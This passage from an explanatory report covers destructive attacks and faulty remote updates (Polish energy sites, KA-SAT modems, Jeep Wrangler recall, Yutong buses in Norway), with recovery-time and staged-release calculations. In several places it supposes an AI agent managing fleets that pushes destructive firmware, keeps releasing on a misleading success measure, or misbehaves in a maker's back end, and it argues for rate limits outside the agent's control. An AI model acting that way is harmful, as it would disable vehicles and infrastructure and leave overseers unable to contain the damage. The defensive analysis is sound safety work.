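Checking signatures might have prevented some of the damage. Some of the controllers could verify the signature on new firmware, but only if their owners turned the feature on, and none had. Turning it on might not have been enough, because the feature had a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. A signature check also doesn't stop someone from deleting files. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reprinted by Manufacturing Business Technology, warned that industrial devices without firmware verification can suffer permanent damage. CISA advised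 operators who can't add verification soon to plan for devices that stop working.

It is less clear whether the damage in Poland was permanent. According to The Record, Dragos found that the attackers had "disabled key equipment beyond repair at the site". This could mean that the equipment could not be repaired at all, or only that it had to be repaired in a workshop. Either way, the substation needed a different controller, at least temporarily. CERT Polska's account of the farms gives no repair times.

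### A steam turbine that restarted and a controller that did not

More is known about the repairs at the smaller of the two heat and power plants, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. (At the larger plant, security software blocked the program meant to wipe the computers.) CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that attackers stopped several of the smaller plant's controllers at about 7 a.m. and locked them with a password. These controllers ran machinery directly, so a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped too.

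The plant's staff began repairs at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity. The controllers could still start and accept a program, and the staff were already in the building and had the backups.

The same method failed on another controller, which linked the plant to the regional grid company. The attackers had corrupted its partition table, the record of where each part of the software is stored in memory. The staff tried a factory reset, but the device still would not start. CERT Polska later examined it in a laboratory and could not recover any data.

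The quick recovery also made it harder to find out what had happened. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that it could not recover them. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so its managers first assumed that an engineer had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. The attackers stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, and could have interfered with the work. CERT Polska needed over three months to reconstruct the attack. Staff who suspected that an AI agent had stopped a turbine would face the same choice between restarting the turbine quickly and preserving the evidence. Copying the logs before each reset would be a reasonable compromise if the machinery can wait a few minutes.

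### The satellite modems of February 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the management system of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote important data in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline, many within about 45 minutes, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

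Viasat said that the modems were "not permanently unusable" and that a factory reset could fully restore them. It repaired some over the air and decided that sending new modems was the most efficient way to deal with the rest. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors, or about 880 a day. The distributors still had to get them to customers, whom Viasat did not usually deal with directly. A repairable device can therefore still be replaced if delivering a new one is easier than repairing the old one on site.

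Some of the modems connected wind turbines to Enercon, the turbines' German manufacturer. Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, Reuters reported in *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept running in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output through separate connections, which is the kind of control that Polish grid operators lost in 2025. Enercon's service staff could no longer see faults and asked the turbines' owners to report them.

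Enercon published two progress reports. On 22 March, 26 days after the attack, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. On 19 April, after 54 days, 1,217 were back online, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. The company had secured a large supply of modems early on, and its service teams were working around the clock. They reconnected an average of 26 farms a day in the first period and 19 a day in the second. The first average probably understates how fast the teams worked once they had the modems. The rate may have fallen later because the remaining farms were harder to reach or repair.

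Enercon reconnected some farms through the mobile phone network instead of replacing their modems. It said a key problem was that many farms had no backup link, and it began preparing kits to add one. A farm that already had a second link could have gone back online without a site visit, although its satellite modem would still have been broken.

### The home routers of October 2023

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, customers of an American internet provider found that their routers had stopped working and showed a steady red light. Support staff told them they would need new routers. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, concluded that someone had deliberately sent the routers malicious firmware. The researchers never recovered the destructive program. They inferred that it had corrupted the firmware, partly because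 the routers had to be replaced. They did not name the provider, but Newsio's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024) noted that the details closely matched Windstream, which had sent its customers new routers.

The number of routers destroyed is uncertain. News reports, such as one by The Hacker News (2024), said more than 600,000 across three models. About a week later, Black Lotus Labs revised its account to "hundreds of thousands" and said ActionTec routers were the main ones affected. The provider may have taken other models offline to limit the damage. The researchers' scans showed about 179,000 internet addresses with ActionTec routers disappearing, so the number destroyed may have been much closer to that than to 600,000.

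Most people can plug in a new router themselves, so the provider needed stock and deliveries more than technicians. Shipping 179,000 routers at the rate Viasat shipped modems would still take about 200 days. Windstream may well have been faster, but Black Lotus Labs doesn't say when the last customer was back online. Much of the provider's territory was rural, and the researchers worried that residents might have lost access to emergency services and video medical appointments.

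### How many days a recovery takes

When crews have to visit the damaged equipment, a simple formula gives the approximate recovery time:

days to recover = sites × (1 − share repaired remotely) / (crews × visits per crew per day)

The formula uses the number of sites because a crew can usually repair several devices on one trip. If three crews each repaired one Polish farm a day, they would need 30 / (3 × 1), or 10 days, to repair 30 farms. If snow or missing settings made each farm take two days, they would need 20 days.

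The table covers a larger fleet of 1,300 sites, about the size of Enercon's, and assumes each crew visits one site a day.

| Crews | No sites repaired remotely | Half repaired remotely | 90% repaired remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 days | 50 days | 10 days |
| 26 | 50 days | 25 days | 5 days |
| 130 | 10 days | 5 days | 1 day |

If 90% of the sites can be repaired remotely, 13 crews can finish as quickly as 130 crews who have to visit every site. An operator can hardly hire and train another 117 crews during an emergency, so the share of sites that can be repaired remotely usually matters more than anything the operator can do after the attack.

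But that share is often close to either zero or 100%. Rivian's faulty update of November 2023 left its trucks able to accept another update, so the company could fix them over the air. An update that leaves one device unable to start will probably do the same to every identical device, which is a common-cause failure. Dragos notes that energy companies often configure many small sites in the same way, which lets an attacker repeat at one site what worked at another. The similarity also helps repair crews, who can use the same spare parts and much the same procedure at every site.

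Enercon's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Enercon at first brought an average of 26 farms a day back online, which corresponds to 26 crews each visiting one farm a day. At that rate, all 1,295 farms would have been back online after 50 days, but 78 were still offline after 54. The formula underestimates how long the end of a recovery takes because it assumes that the last site is no harder to repair than the first.

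It also assumes that every crew has the parts it needs. If a supplier can deliver only 20 controllers a day, replacing 1,300 takes 65 days, whether there are 26 crews or 130. Recovery takes at least the longer of the crews' working time and the delivery time, plus any wait for the first delivery. Keeping spare controllers in a warehouse shortens that wait, but the owner has to buy them in advance and keep their software up to date.

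### Limiting the damage before anyone notices

Many of the KA-SAT modems dropped offline in about 45 minutes, but Enercon's recovery was still unfinished after 54 days. If an AI agent that manages a fleet of devices sent out destructive firmware by mistake, someone might stop the agent within an hour and still face weeks of repairs, because stopping it would protect only the devices it had not yet reached.

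An operator can put fewer devices at risk by limiting how many can receive new firmware each day. If the back end of the 1,300-site fleet allowed only 20 sites to update each day and someone noticed the problem after two days, 40 sites would need a visit. Twenty-six crews could repair those in two days, compared with 50 days for the whole fleet. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, and someone has to check the first sites before the next ones update. The limit also slows urgent security fixes, which would take 65 days to reach every site.

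The attackers reached the controllers through the Polish farms' own networks, so a limit in a manufacturer's back end would not have protected the farms. A physical switch on each controller, which someone must turn before the firmware can change, would have been more effective against the corrupted firmware. But every legitimate update would also need a site visit, and with 26 crews a single security patch would take 50 days to install across 1,300 sites.

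## The update that cut power in moving Jeeps, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update installed only after the owner accepted it in a pop-up on the dashboard screen. Many owners accepted, and over the weekend some of their cars lost power while moving.

FCA US, the American subsidiary of Jeep's owner, Stellantis, described the fault a week later in a recall report to the US road-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update changed the firmware of the telematics box module, the computer that connects the car to the back end. This module also exchanges messages with the hybrid control processor, which helps run the petrol engine and electric motor. After the update, communication between the two could be incomplete, which could make the processor reset. If it reset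 on the road, the car could lose power without warning.

The recall covered 24,238 cars in the United States, from model years 2023 to 2025. The Car Guide (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada. FCA US estimated that all of the American cars had the faulty software, but nobody has published a count of how many lost power.

### What drivers reported

By 15 October, FCA US had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, and Canada's transport ministry had received seven. These counts probably overlap. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. It confirmed that cars could lose power while moving, but the recall report gives no speeds.

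The reported speeds at which the Jeeps lost power come from owners. Kerry Hollis, who works in IT at a bank, told the technology news site The Stack that the power failed at low speed near home, where it was easy to pull over and restart. Stephen Gutowski, who runs a news site, had read about the problem before driving, so he tried the car in a parking lot. After about half a mile it stopped responding to the accelerator, displayed an instruction to shift into park, and then would not go back into drive.

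The most alarming accounts are anonymous. One Reddit user described losing power at 65 miles per hour in the left lane and crossing four lanes to reach the shoulder. The Autopian's *Jeep Owners Are Reporting That An OTA Software Update Is Disabling Their Vehicles* quoted the post and noted that it could not be verified, although a large dealer confirmed that several customers had the same fault. A forum user wrote that the parking brake had locked at 70 miles per hour with a truck close behind. The recall report mentions only a loss of power, so the claim about the brake needs better evidence. But at least some of the failures probably happened on a highway, given how many cars had the software and how soon into a drive it could fail.

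### Withdrawn within a day or so, unresolved for weeks

Jeep cancelled the update the same day, according to a company representative on an owners' forum. The representative also asked owners who had already installed it to "exercise extreme caution". On Saturday evening the company sent a second update that restored the previous software, according to a notice to dealers cited in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025). The rollback needed no approval, but the car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in a place with good mobile coverage. Gutowski's car received it on Sunday morning and then drove normally.

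Other owners waited longer. A week after the release, Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers*, found that many owners whose cars had been towed to dealers still didn't have them back. Some dealers had not known the update had caused the problem.

Owners also had trouble finding out which software they had. The version number on the screen was for the infotainment system, which the update had not changed, so it stayed the same after both the faulty update and the fix. An owner posting as kswzzl on the forum Hacker News complained that Jeep had sent no official notice by Monday morning and that there was no way to tell whether either update had arrived. UN Regulation 156, which does not apply in the United States, requires carmakers to be able to tell drivers whether an update succeeded. Owners who suspected a problem could refuse the faulty update, but those who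 accepted it could not check whether their car was safe to drive.

The formal process began after the fix had gone out. On Tuesday 14 October, FCA US's safety office opened an investigation, and NHTSA called about the complaints. The company decided on the 16th that the cars had a safety defect and filed the recall report on the 17th. In a notice to dealers, *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US told them not to sell affected cars and said it was still developing a final remedy. The remedy was still in development when the company wrote to owners on 20 November, according to a copy of the regulator's recall entry, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

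It is not entirely clear what the weekend fix did. The dealers' notice that Bell saw described restoring the old software, and the Canadian recall also mentions an over-the-air update, while the American recall report describes "an update to the backend policy". These may be the same thing, if the policy is the server rule that sets which version each car should have. But if every car had gone back to working software, it is hard to see why dealers still could not sell them. Perhaps FCA US could not be sure that every car had received the fix, or perhaps the old software also needed a change.

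### The steps of a careful release

A carmaker normally starts with a bench test, in which engineers connect the car's computers together outside the car and run the new software on them. The recall report doesn't explain how the fault got past Stellantis's tests. Gutowski's car failed within half a mile, so a short drive in a car like that one would have revealed the fault. But if a fault shows in only 1 car in 500, testing five cars would reveal it only about 1% of the time.

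The next step is to send the update to a small group of customers' cars and wait to see whether problems appear. Engineers call this a canary deployment. CrowdStrike, a security company, promised to begin its releases this way after its faulty update disabled more than eight million Windows computers in July 2024. The Stack's editor called this a fairly basic control and was struck by how many organisations skip it.

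FCA US may have released the October update in phases. It had promised a "phased roll-out" for an earlier update to the same module in a May 2025 bulletin, *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025). If the October release was also phased, the phases were too large or too close together, because the recall covers more than 24,000 cars and Jeep cancelled the update within a day or so. The timing made matters worse, because most owners would have discovered the fault on Saturday, when fewer engineers and support staff were working.

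A person or program also has to notice the problem and halt the release. A back end that counted only completed installations would have recorded a success, because the software installed properly and failed later. An AI agent that managed the release by that measure would have kept sending the update. A better measure is how often the hybrid control processor resets in updated cars, compared with cars still running the old software. But the telematics module also sends this data, and a faulty module might send nothing. The release should therefore stop if updated cars either report errors or send unusually little data.

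Jeep already installed updates only in parked cars, and that did not prevent the failure. The May bulletin required the car to be in park with the ignition off. On Hacker News, kswzzl wrote that the update had installed while the car was parked and that the failure came an hour or two later, in reply to some readers who assumed that the cars had been updating on the highway.

Rolling back the update helped, but only after people had found the fault. Android phones can return automatically to a second stored copy when new software fails to start, but a similar system probably would not have switched the Jeeps back, because their new software started without trouble. Jeep had to decide to restore the old version and then get it to each car.

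Sending the update to a small group first, then waiting long enough for those people to drive, would probably have limited the harm most. Designing the hybrid control processor to ignore incomplete messages from the telematics module and keep running might have prevented the power losses altogether. A bad update to the module might then have left the owner without some connected services for a weekend. This design would also protect a driver if an intruder or a misbehaving agent took control of the module.

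### A fault in 1 car in 500

Suppose a new version makes 1 car in 500 lose power, and the carmaker first sends it to 1,000 cars chosen at random. On average, two of them will fail. The chance that at least one fails is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − share of cars that fail)^(cars in the first group)

The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. The carmaker would miss the fault about one time in seven, even if it heard about every failure.

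In practice some owners restart the car and forget about it, or blame something else. The table shows how much this matters.

| Cars in the first group | Every failure reported | Half reported | One in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 500 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 2,300 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 1,000 cars, automatic reporting of every failure works much better than relying on one owner in ten to complain. It even works better than relying on such complaints from a group more than twice as large. But if engineers dismiss a single failure as a coincidence and stop the release only after a second, the chance of stopping it falls from 86% to 59%.

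The formula assumes that the first group resembles the rest of the fleet. If the fault affects only one model year and the first group consists of employees with newer cars, the chance of seeing it is zero, however many employees take part. Similarly, a first group that tries the update in July will miss a fault that appears only in freezing weather.

In a fleet the size of the American recall, sending an update with a 1-in-500 fault to every car at once would stop about 48 cars. Updating 1,000 cars first would reduce the average to about eight. Two of those would be in the first group, and roughly six more would come from the times the carmaker misses the fault and updates the rest.

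The Jeep fault was evidently more common than that. NHTSA's 200 complaints amount to about one for every 120 recalled cars, and presumably not every owner whose car failed complained. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have produced about eight complaints. The number might have been lower, since many owners learned from forums that the update was the cause, and with only 1,000 cars updated there would have been fewer posts to read. Still, eight complaints about the same sudden loss of power ought to have been enough to stop the release.

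### What it costs to wait

Delaying an update is risky if it repairs a dangerous fault. Suppose the cars already have a fault that makes 1 in 10,000 of them lose power each day. Without remote updates, owners would have to visit a workshop for the repair. If they took 90 days on average, a fleet of 24,238 cars would suffer about 218 power losses, more than four times the 48 that would result if a careless carmaker sent everyone a remote update with a 1-in-500 fault.

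Trying the update on the first 1,000 cars for one day before sending it to the rest of the fleet would add about two power losses from the old fault, but would prevent about 40 if the update is faulty. The one-day wait is therefore worthwhile if at least one update in 17 has such a fault and it shows up within the day. A seven-day wait would add about 16 power losses, so on the same assumptions, around two updates in five would have to be faulty to justify it.

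Most updates are less urgent. The earlier update in the May bulletin added Active Cabin Ventilation, and a month's delay would have endangered no one. The October update was meant to patch the telematics system, but it is unclear what it was supposed to fix. Unless it closed a serious security hole, waiting a week would have harmed owners very little.

### Anti-theft devices that owners must update themselves

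Millions of cars contain a device that no one can update remotely. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six security systems that dealers or owners add to cars and that people control from a phone over Bluetooth. Three had robust security, but KARR, CarLink and Rockledge had critical flaws.

KARR is by far the most common of these. Since 2017, dealers, mainly in Southern California, have fitted it under the dashboard to track their stock and prevent theft, and then offered it to the buyer as a paid upgrade. The device stays active even if the buyer declines. The researchers first identified 1.4 million vulnerable cars and later raised their estimate to at least 2.2 million, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*.

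An attacker up to five yards (about 4.5 metres) away can lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights and prevent the car from starting. The university explains that the device cannot block the engine once the car is running, so an attacker could strand a driver but could not cut power on the highway, as the Jeep update did. Opening the door does not start the car, but a thief who is inside can use locksmiths' tools to drive it away. Public databases of Bluetooth signals also record where such devices have been, which could help someone find a particular car.

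All KARR devices use the same secret key, so once the researchers had worked it out, they could control any of them. Medam and Bruce warn against sharing keys in this way. The devices' short range limits the damage. If they had been connected to the mobile network and used the same key, one attacker might have been able to immobilise 2.2 million parked cars from another continent.

The lack of a network connection also slows the repair. The researchers told KARR about the flaw on 21 January 2025. Acrisure, the company that sells the device, took some initial steps and released a firmware update on 20 July 2026, 18 months later. Each owner has to download the KARR app and use it to install the update. Many owners don't know that they have the device. Others bought the car second-hand, in some cases as far away as Japan. A sticker reading "KARR" or "SWDS" on the driver's window can indicate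 that a car has one. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting and reconnecting wires that run to the car's computers and ignition.

If one owner in ten installed the update in the first year, nearly 2 million cars would still be vulnerable. Jeep, by comparison, began repairing its cars about a day after its update broke them. An advantage of the slow method is that a faulty KARR update would also spread slowly, so Acrisure could withdraw it before most owners had heard of it.

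The researchers recommend that anyone connecting a new phone to such a device should have to press a button inside the car. This would stop a stranger standing outside, or software on a phone in the next parking space, from connecting, and it would add a few seconds to something owners rarely do.

### The Porsches that stopped in Russia

Porsches in Russia were immobilised in late November 2025 after their alarm modules lost a satellite signal. No faulty update has been reported. Rolf, a dealership group, saw requests for help surge on Friday 28 November. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reported that the problem affected all models and engine types, while ThaiCERT limited it to cars with combustion engines.

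Ynet's *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* says that the module treated the loss of reception as a sign of jamming or theft. This does not explain why the signal disappeared. It is also incomplete, because cars lose reception when parked underground, so the module must have required a longer loss, or some further sign of trouble, before it acted.

BB.LV's *In Russia, hundreds of Porsches suddenly turned into 'bricks'* (2025) reports that some owners suspected electronic interference. This is plausible because Russia often jams satellite navigation to hinder Ukrainian drones. Interference could also have caused the similar but rarer problems that Rolf mentioned with Mercedes-Benz cars, which could still be driven. But jamming had been common for years, and it does not easily explain a sudden surge of problems in Moscow and Krasnodar, which are more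 than 1,000 kilometres apart. A fault in the satellite service, or in the servers behind the alarm, would fit the timing better.

A deliberate shutdown, which Rolf thought possible, would look much the same to the driver. According to heise online, Porsche said that the alarm was a version specific to Russia, that the parent company was not responsible for it and that other markets were unaffected. Either a shutdown aimed at Russia or an accidental failure of a service used only there would leave other markets unaffected. Records from the alarm's servers could show whether someone sent a command or the connection failed, but nobody has published them.

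Owners could get their cars back without settling the question. Some disconnected the battery for up to ten hours, and Rolf reset or removed the alarm modules in other cars. A thief with enough time could presumably do the same. But Porsche had suspended its business in Russia in 2022, so owners there could hardly have counted on it for a fix.

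## Norway's test of what a bus maker can change remotely

In 2025 Ruter, the company responsible for public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tried to find out in advance what could stop its buses. The Jeep and Porsche owners had learned this about their cars only when the cars stopped. People in Oslo and Akershus make more than a million journeys a day, and Ruter expects its vehicles to help evacuate them in a crisis. By August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China, and Oslo had another 76 on order, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

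### Two buses inside a mountain

In a project named Lion Cage, Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Rock blocks radio signals, so the testers could presumably control what reached each bus and observe what it transmitted, which is hard on a street with mobile coverage.

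Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes concerns that someone might use the buses' cameras for surveillance, or that a supplier might use its digital access to interfere with a bus. Ruter considered the VDL bus "not that interesting" because it could not receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

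Experts also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The provider has since fixed them. Ruter does not describe what the flaws allowed, but an outsider might have been able to use some of Yutong's access, as with Solarman's inverter platform.

### Access without misuse

Ruter published its results in late October 2025. The testers had found a connection from the manufacturer to the battery controls. Ruter reported no case of anyone disabling a bus, and its account doesn't mention the testers trying to stop one over the network. A week after the results were published, Fortune (2025) went further than Ruter and wrote that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. The evidence would have been stronger if the testers had sent a command through the connection in the mine and watched whether the bus stopped.

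The test also can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because it compared a new Yutong with a three-year-old VDL. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro can receive over-the-air updates too. Ruter later wrote that its findings concerned the technology connecting modern buses to the internet, wherever the buses were made.

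Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that over-the-air updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt, according to the company, but where the data is stored has little bearing on who can send commands to a bus.

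Ruter and Yutong may partly be talking about different things. Yutong's list of unconnected systems leaves out the battery, and a bus whose battery shuts off will stop even if nobody can control its motor or brakes remotely. But Ruter's finding is hard to reconcile with Yutong's claim that updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostics. A wiring diagram and a copy of the firmware would probably settle the disagreement, but neither company has published them.

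### Why Ruter did not simply disconnect the buses

Removing the SIM card would eliminate the risk of remote access, but Land Transport Guru notes that it would also cut the bus off from other systems. The maker could no longer send a fix or diagnose faults remotely, which is what happened to Enercon with its wind turbines.

Before removing the cards from a whole fleet, an operator would also need to check that a bus doesn't react to a lost connection as the Porsches in Russia did, though nothing suggests that Yutong's buses would.

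Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway, who worked on Lion Cage, is sceptical of this remedy. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem.

Ruter chose to keep the connection and control what passes through it. The Yutong bus's systems are not closely integrated, and only one route leads from outside to its critical functions, so equipment on that route can hold an incoming update while Ruter's staff examine it. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, says that mechanisms to monitor and delay signals are now in place. The company is also developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because it expects them to be more integrated and harder to secure.

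The staff can see when a delayed update arrived and how large it is, but if it is encrypted, they may need the maker's help to read it. Even an unencrypted update consists largely of machine code that could take specialists weeks to analyse. It may be more practical to install the update on one bus and drive it for a few days, which amounts to a staged release controlled by the operator. A command to shut off the battery would be easier to assess, since there is rarely a good reason to send one to a bus carrying passengers.

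Delaying updates also delays security fixes, and it would not help against a rule already in the firmware, like the one that may have stopped Deye's inverters.

The same equipment could protect the buses from a misbehaving AI agent in the maker's back end, because it can delay a message regardless of who or what sent it. It would not protect them from an agent that Ruter used to manage the buses if that agent's commands entered on the bus's side of the equipment. Ruter would need a separate limit on those commands.

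### How long an inspection stays valid

Some of Ruter's findings should hold after future updates. The bus has a single route to its critical functions partly because of its wiring. An update cannot add a cable, though it might activate a radio already in the bus. But the next update can change how the bus responds to a message, because that depends on its firmware. Similarly, an engineer could check Yutong's statement about physical connections by opening up a bus, but an operator would have to keep checking that Yutong asks for approval before each update, as it promised.

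Even a statement about hardware may need correcting. Ruter first reported that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, but its June 2026 page says they send images over the internet, through a retrofitted system and only to the operators. The Danish transport company Movia had told the municipalities that own it that the Yutong bus could not be driven remotely because its cameras were offline. That conclusion may well be right, since driving a bus remotely requires more than images of the road, but Movia's reason no longer holds.

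Movia's contracts with bus operators can last up to 14 years, and it cannot demand new vehicles during that time. If a maker sent four updates a year, a bus could receive 56 during one contract. When updates are more frequent than tests, the most that testing can cover is:

share of time on tested software = time between updates / time between tests

A bus updated every three months and tested once a year would run tested software at most 25% of the time, and only if each test came right after an update. If the tests fell at random times, the average would be 12.5%.

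Holding each update until someone has tested it would raise the share to 100%. This is a major advantage of Ruter's approach if the tests are quick enough to do 56 times. But however often inspectors examined the bus, they would learn little about how Yutong decides what to send. The bus and its SIM card would look exactly the same if Yutong let an AI agent make those decisions.

### Questionnaires in Denmark

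Movia had begun asking about Chinese buses before Ruter published its results. Its November 2025 briefing, reproduced in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), lists 262 Yutongs among the 613 electric buses needed for a normal weekday. Movia expected Chinese models to make up 80% of its electric buses from summer 2027. Using European buses instead would raise operators' costs by 2.2% to 4.5%.

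The briefing includes a September 2025 letter from SAMSIK, the Danish agency for civil security. SAMSIK knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. But it advised Movia to consider whether attackers could use one compromised component, shared by many buses, to attack part or all of the fleet, which would be a common-cause failure. SAMSIK noted that a component from any manufacturer might have such a weakness. Movia's chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, also said "This is not a Chinese bus problem", according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

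On 16 September 2026, Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Yutong scored 100% for software updates, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so the score shows only that Yutong described a sound process. Yutong maintains that remote control is impossible, so its answers could easily omit a connection like the one Ruter reported.

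Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported later that month, in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, that Movia had nevertheless decided to tighten security. It plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, software updates and the reporting of security incidents. Such terms could require a maker to announce each update in advance, which would make unannounced updates easier to spot.

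### Workshop updates in Britain and Australia

In January 2026, the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the government was still looking into the Norwegian reports, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). When the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave Parliament's Transport Committee the government's conclusion on 22 May, she said that just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses were Yutongs and that she considered the risk managed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

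Her main reason was that mechanics update these buses in workshops and garages rather than over the air. Britain's vehicle approval agency had found that the update procedures met the government's security expectations. The government had also adopted UN regulations R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates. Yutong and its British dealer, Pelican, had already said in November 2025 that Pelican controlled the updates and had to visit each vehicle to install them (routeone, *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports*, 2025).

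Workshop updates suit buses better than private cars or inverters because buses regularly return to a depot. They also let the operator know when the software changes. But even if mechanics must install updates by hand, the maker may still be able to reach the bus remotely. To rule that out, someone would have to examine a British Yutong bus as Ruter examined its own, including any SIM card and what it connects to.

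Canberra has come closer to ruling out remote updates to its buses. Transport minister Chris Steel told the ACT Legislative Assembly that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on the city's Yutongs and that the territory's transport agency installed the software itself. The supplier also said that in Australia it did not sell the model used in Europe, so Ruter's results may not apply there. Singapore's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had denied that the country's electric buses could receive remote commands, and that independent technical assessments were under way.

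### Rules about who supplies the vehicle or its software

Norway's government has proposed security guidance for public bodies that buy buses, and an exemption from the zero-emission requirement when security makes it necessary, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, argues that strict environmental rules have helped increase the share of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026. The exemption would give buyers more suppliers to choose from, but a diesel bus can also have a SIM card and receive remote updates.

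The United States has gone further with cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting connected-vehicle technology from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. It covers software for automated driving, and hardware and software for communicating with the outside world. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027, so they now apply to the newest cars. The hardware restrictions begin with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars containing this technology in the United States, even if they build them there.

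Unlike the FCC's inverter listing, which depends largely on where a product is made, the Commerce rule depends mainly on who controls the companies behind the technology. Carmakers may keep using Chinese or Russian software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. This condition addresses future updates more directly than a single inspection can. But the department relies heavily on carmakers' own declarations that they comply, and the rule does not prevent harmful updates from other suppliers, such as the update that cut power in Jeeps.

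The rule would not cover Ruter's Yutong bus, because it applies only to vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded. The Commerce Department said when it issued the rule that it planned a separate one for trucks and buses.

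## Electronic doors during a network failure: Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, which runs its own worldwide network, cut itself off from its own computers by mistake. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Before engineers could repair the network, some of them had to get into the buildings that housed it.

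### One maintenance command

In an engineering post the day after the failure, Facebook (2021) described the backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check how much capacity was available took down every connection in the backbone. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it but failed to because of a bug.

A safety rule then made the outage worse. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. Facebook's DNS servers send other networks the routes for reaching them, but they stop if they lose contact with the data centres, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. The rule makes sense when one site has a problem and others can take over. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers stopped sending routes, and nobody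 outside could find Facebook's servers. The Porsche alarm modules in Russia had a similar weakness.

Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook's separate emergency network, known as out-of-band access, was also down, for reasons the post does not explain.

The company therefore sent engineers to the data centres. These buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook wrote that the procedures letting people enter and work on the equipment took extra time to activate, but it did not say how much.

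Once the backbone was working again, the engineers restored the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had practised gradual recovery in drills that took a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

### What Facebook confirmed about the doors

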